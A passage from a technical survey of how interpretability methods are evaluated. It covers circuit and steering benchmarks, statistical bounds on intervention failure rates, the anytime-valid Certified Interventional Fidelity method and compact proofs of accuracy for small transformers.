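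For circuits, combining several methods raised the best performance ratio on GPT-2 Small from 2.30 to 2.43. A ratio this far above 1 means the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the network does, so the increase doesn't show that they describe the network more accurately. Another team discarded connections whose effects changed sign when it resampled the data, and matched the network's behaviour especially closely on several tasks. No entry scored best on both measures. One had a model distance of 0.02 on GPT-2 Small but 0.57 on Qwen-2.5, not far from a random circuit's score.

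The benchmark makes methods comparable and specifies what is tested, but it only partly covers side effects. The questions about cities check for them, since changing a city's country should leave its continent unchanged. The circuit track, however, does not measure effects on other abilities. The variable track also excludes every example the model gets wrong, although developers often want control because the model makes mistakes.

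### Measuring what an operator can achieve

Researchers can also measure results directly. They can score steering by its success minus its damage, as AxBench does in a simple form, or estimate the reachable set, as Cheng and colleagues did by sampling conversations. The table compares these with the measures of explanations:

| Measure | Penalizes side effects? | Can it fall when correct knowledge is added? |
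|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Only in outputs that the high-level model includes | Yes, unless the list of tests is fixed |
| Circuit faithfulness | No | Yes |
| Best steering result, net of damage | Yes, for the damage tested | No, since operators can keep using the older method |
| Reachable set | No | No, since a new permitted input can only add outputs |

All four measures allow fair comparisons if researchers hold the inputs and permitted interventions fixed. The two measures of results are better for judging control, but they are slow to reflect new knowledge. Someone might discover how a model recognizes tests years before anyone uses the discovery to improve a score. A reachable set shows only that some input produces an output, so an operator may still not know which input to use. A developer who wants to track progress needs at least one measure of results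 and one of predictions on a fixed list.

### Failures that a good score can hide

Suppose that an intervention succeeds in 1,000 independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If a model completes about 1,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To lower the bound to one in a million, they would need about three million tests without a failure.

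The tests also have to be independent. If the 1,000 requests are rewordings of ten originals, and every rewording gives the same result as its original, the developer has in effect run ten tests, and the bound rises to 26%. Both bounds apply only to requests of the kind tested.

When a 95% average hides total failure on one kind of input, the cost depends on where people use the intervention. Suppose that it works on every English request and on no others, and that 95% of the test requests are in English:

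| Where the intervention is used | Share of requests in English | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| In the test | 95% | 95% |
| In a product with many foreign users | 60% | 60% |
| Against an attacker who knows the weakness | 0% | 0% |

A random sample of 1,000 requests would include about 50 in other languages, so sorting the results by language would reveal the problem. Developers can do this only for groups they think of. If the intervention failed on an unknown group that made up one request in 1,000, there would be a 37% chance that the sample contained none of that group's requests. Testing a known group separately takes little work, since 59 tests without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the group's failure rate is below about 5%.

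### Certified Interventional Fidelity

The calculation above assumes that the developer decides on 1,000 tests in advance. In practice, researchers often check the results as they go, stop when they look good, and search for more failures like those they have found. Asiaee designed Certified Interventional Fidelity, published in July 2026, to give valid bounds even when they do.

The researcher first declares the populations of inputs and interventions, as before, and chooses a score between 0 and 1 to average over them. The score might be 1 whenever a network and a proposed explanation disagree after a swap, so that the average is the rate of disagreement. If the researcher fixes the number of tests, n, in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error

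√( ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n )

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points.

Repeated checking undermines guarantees of this kind, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. With the usual 95% interval, checking after each of five equal batches raises the probability of at least one miss to about 14%, and checking after each of ten raises it to about 19%. A researcher who stops at the first favourable result is quite likely to stop at one of these misses.

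One way to fix this is to divide the 5%, written δ, among all possible stopping points. Asiaee gives the nth test a share of 6δ ÷ (π²n²), and the shares never total more than δ, however long testing continues. The bound is then "anytime-valid", so the researcher can check the results after every test and stop at any point. This widens the margin, to 9.5 points after 1,000 tests.

A cleverer fix uses betting. Suppose someone claims that the explanation disagrees with the network 10% of the time, and a sceptic who thinks the rate is lower starts with $1 and bets against the claim. The sceptic's money grows by 5% each time the two agree and shrinks by 45% each time they disagree. If the claim is true, the game is fair, since 0.9 × 5% equals 0.1 × 45%. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, so the sceptic can reject the claim with 95% confidence as soon as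 they reach $20. If the explanation never disagrees with the network, this takes 62 tests, because 1.05⁶² is just over 20. Asiaee's version adjusts the size of the bets as results arrive. When he compared a network with an exact copy of itself, the betting method needed 64 tests to confirm at least 90% agreement, while the version based on Hoeffding's inequality needed 889.

Searching for failures can also inflate the measured failure rate. Suppose 10% of the possible interventions are hard and always fail, while the rest always succeed. If a researcher makes half of the tests hard ones, 50% of the tests will fail instead of 10%. To correct this, the researcher multiplies each result by that kind of intervention's share of the stated population and divides by its share of the tests. Each hard test then counts as 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 of a failure, and the average returns to 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. Asiaee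 also keeps a fixed part of the sampling random, which prevents any single result from getting a very large weight.

He tried the method on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, simplified by removing half of the 512 units in one layer, and on circuits for the sentences about two names in GPT-2 Small. For GPT-2, the score is the share of the correct behaviour that returns when researchers restore the circuit's activations:

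| Claim | Estimated score | Tests needed, Hoeffding | Tests needed, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified digit network agrees at least 90% of the time | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Agrees at least 95% of the time | 99.0% | 6,888 | 252 |
| 13 heads restore at least 90% of the behaviour | 97.2% | 1,875 | 102 |
| 13 heads restore at least 95% | 97.2% | More than 2,000 | 357 |

The digit network results come from mild swaps, in which each unit had a 0.1 probability of being swapped. At a probability of 0.5, the same simplified network agreed only 69% of the time, and no simplified version reached 90%.

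The intervals also help show whether a difference between circuits is real. A circuit of seven heads scored 95.9%, slightly less than the 96.4% for three heads. The betting margins are about half a percentage point on each side, so the two intervals overlap, and the drop may be due to chance rather than another case of added components lowering a score.

Searching for failures with a method that learned from earlier ones took more tests than random sampling. To show that a poor simplification agreed less than 70% of the time, random sampling took a median of 88 tests and the learning method took 118. To confirm that a good one agreed at least 90% of the time, random sampling took 1,217 and the learning method took 3,800. Each median comes from only five runs, but the results give no reason to abandon random sampling when the goal is to estimate an average.

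In 500 simulated runs for each setting, some with constant checking, the intervals contained the true value at the stated rate or higher. Certified Interventional Fidelity therefore makes a score more trustworthy as an estimate. Asiaee acknowledges that it can't show whether the researcher chose the right score or the right population. It also still estimates an average, so the problem of hidden groups remains.

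### Proof instead of sampling

A mathematical proof can replace 95% confidence with certainty. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of small transformers to prove minimum levels of accuracy. The researchers trained 151 models to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 and found that they all work in much the same way. A single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one less, and copies what it attends to.

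The simplest proof runs a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. An explanation can make the proof shorter. Because the attention head only blends its inputs, the researchers could show that a model that is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, must also be right on the more varied ones. Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation and assume the worst about whatever it leaves out:

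| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining two parts | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first and loses less than five points. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, those based on a closer description of the model tended to prove a higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading explanations by such proofs because this rewards both accuracy and simplicity. This method also meets the requirement that correct knowledge shouldn't lower the score, since earlier proofs remain valid when someone finds a better one.

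Sampling takes far less computation for the same models. With one failure in 1,000 random inputs, a researcher could be 95% confident that accuracy is above 99.5%. The proof of 95.3% is certain, but it also describes an average over all sequences, and the unproved 4.7% could contain every sequence that matters to a particular user. A proof must cover every input in the stated set to rule out failures altogether.

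The approaches have reached very different scales:

| Approach | Largest models tested | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark | 8 billion weights, on short tasks with known answers | Which methods score better on average |
| Certified Interventional Fidelity | GPT-2 Small, 124 million weights | An average, with a stated confidence |
| Gross and colleagues' compact proofs | One attention layer, about 8,300 weights | A minimum average accuracy, with certainty |

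Later researchers have extended compact proofs, and Hadad and colleagues' verification of image-recognition circuits pursues a related goal. But Gross and colleagues identify a serious obstacle to applying compact proofs to larger models. Suppose that an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which could shift the output by 0.01 in either direction, and that the model gives a wrong answer if the total shift exceeds 0.5. If the directions are random, this happens less than once in a million inputs. A worst-case proof has to allow for a total shift of 1, so it can't guarantee that any answer is correct. Real networks have many more such effects, spread over many layers. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical total shift instead of the largest possible one. That could make larger models manageable, but it would give little protection against an attacker, who looks for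 inputs on which the small effects all push the same way.
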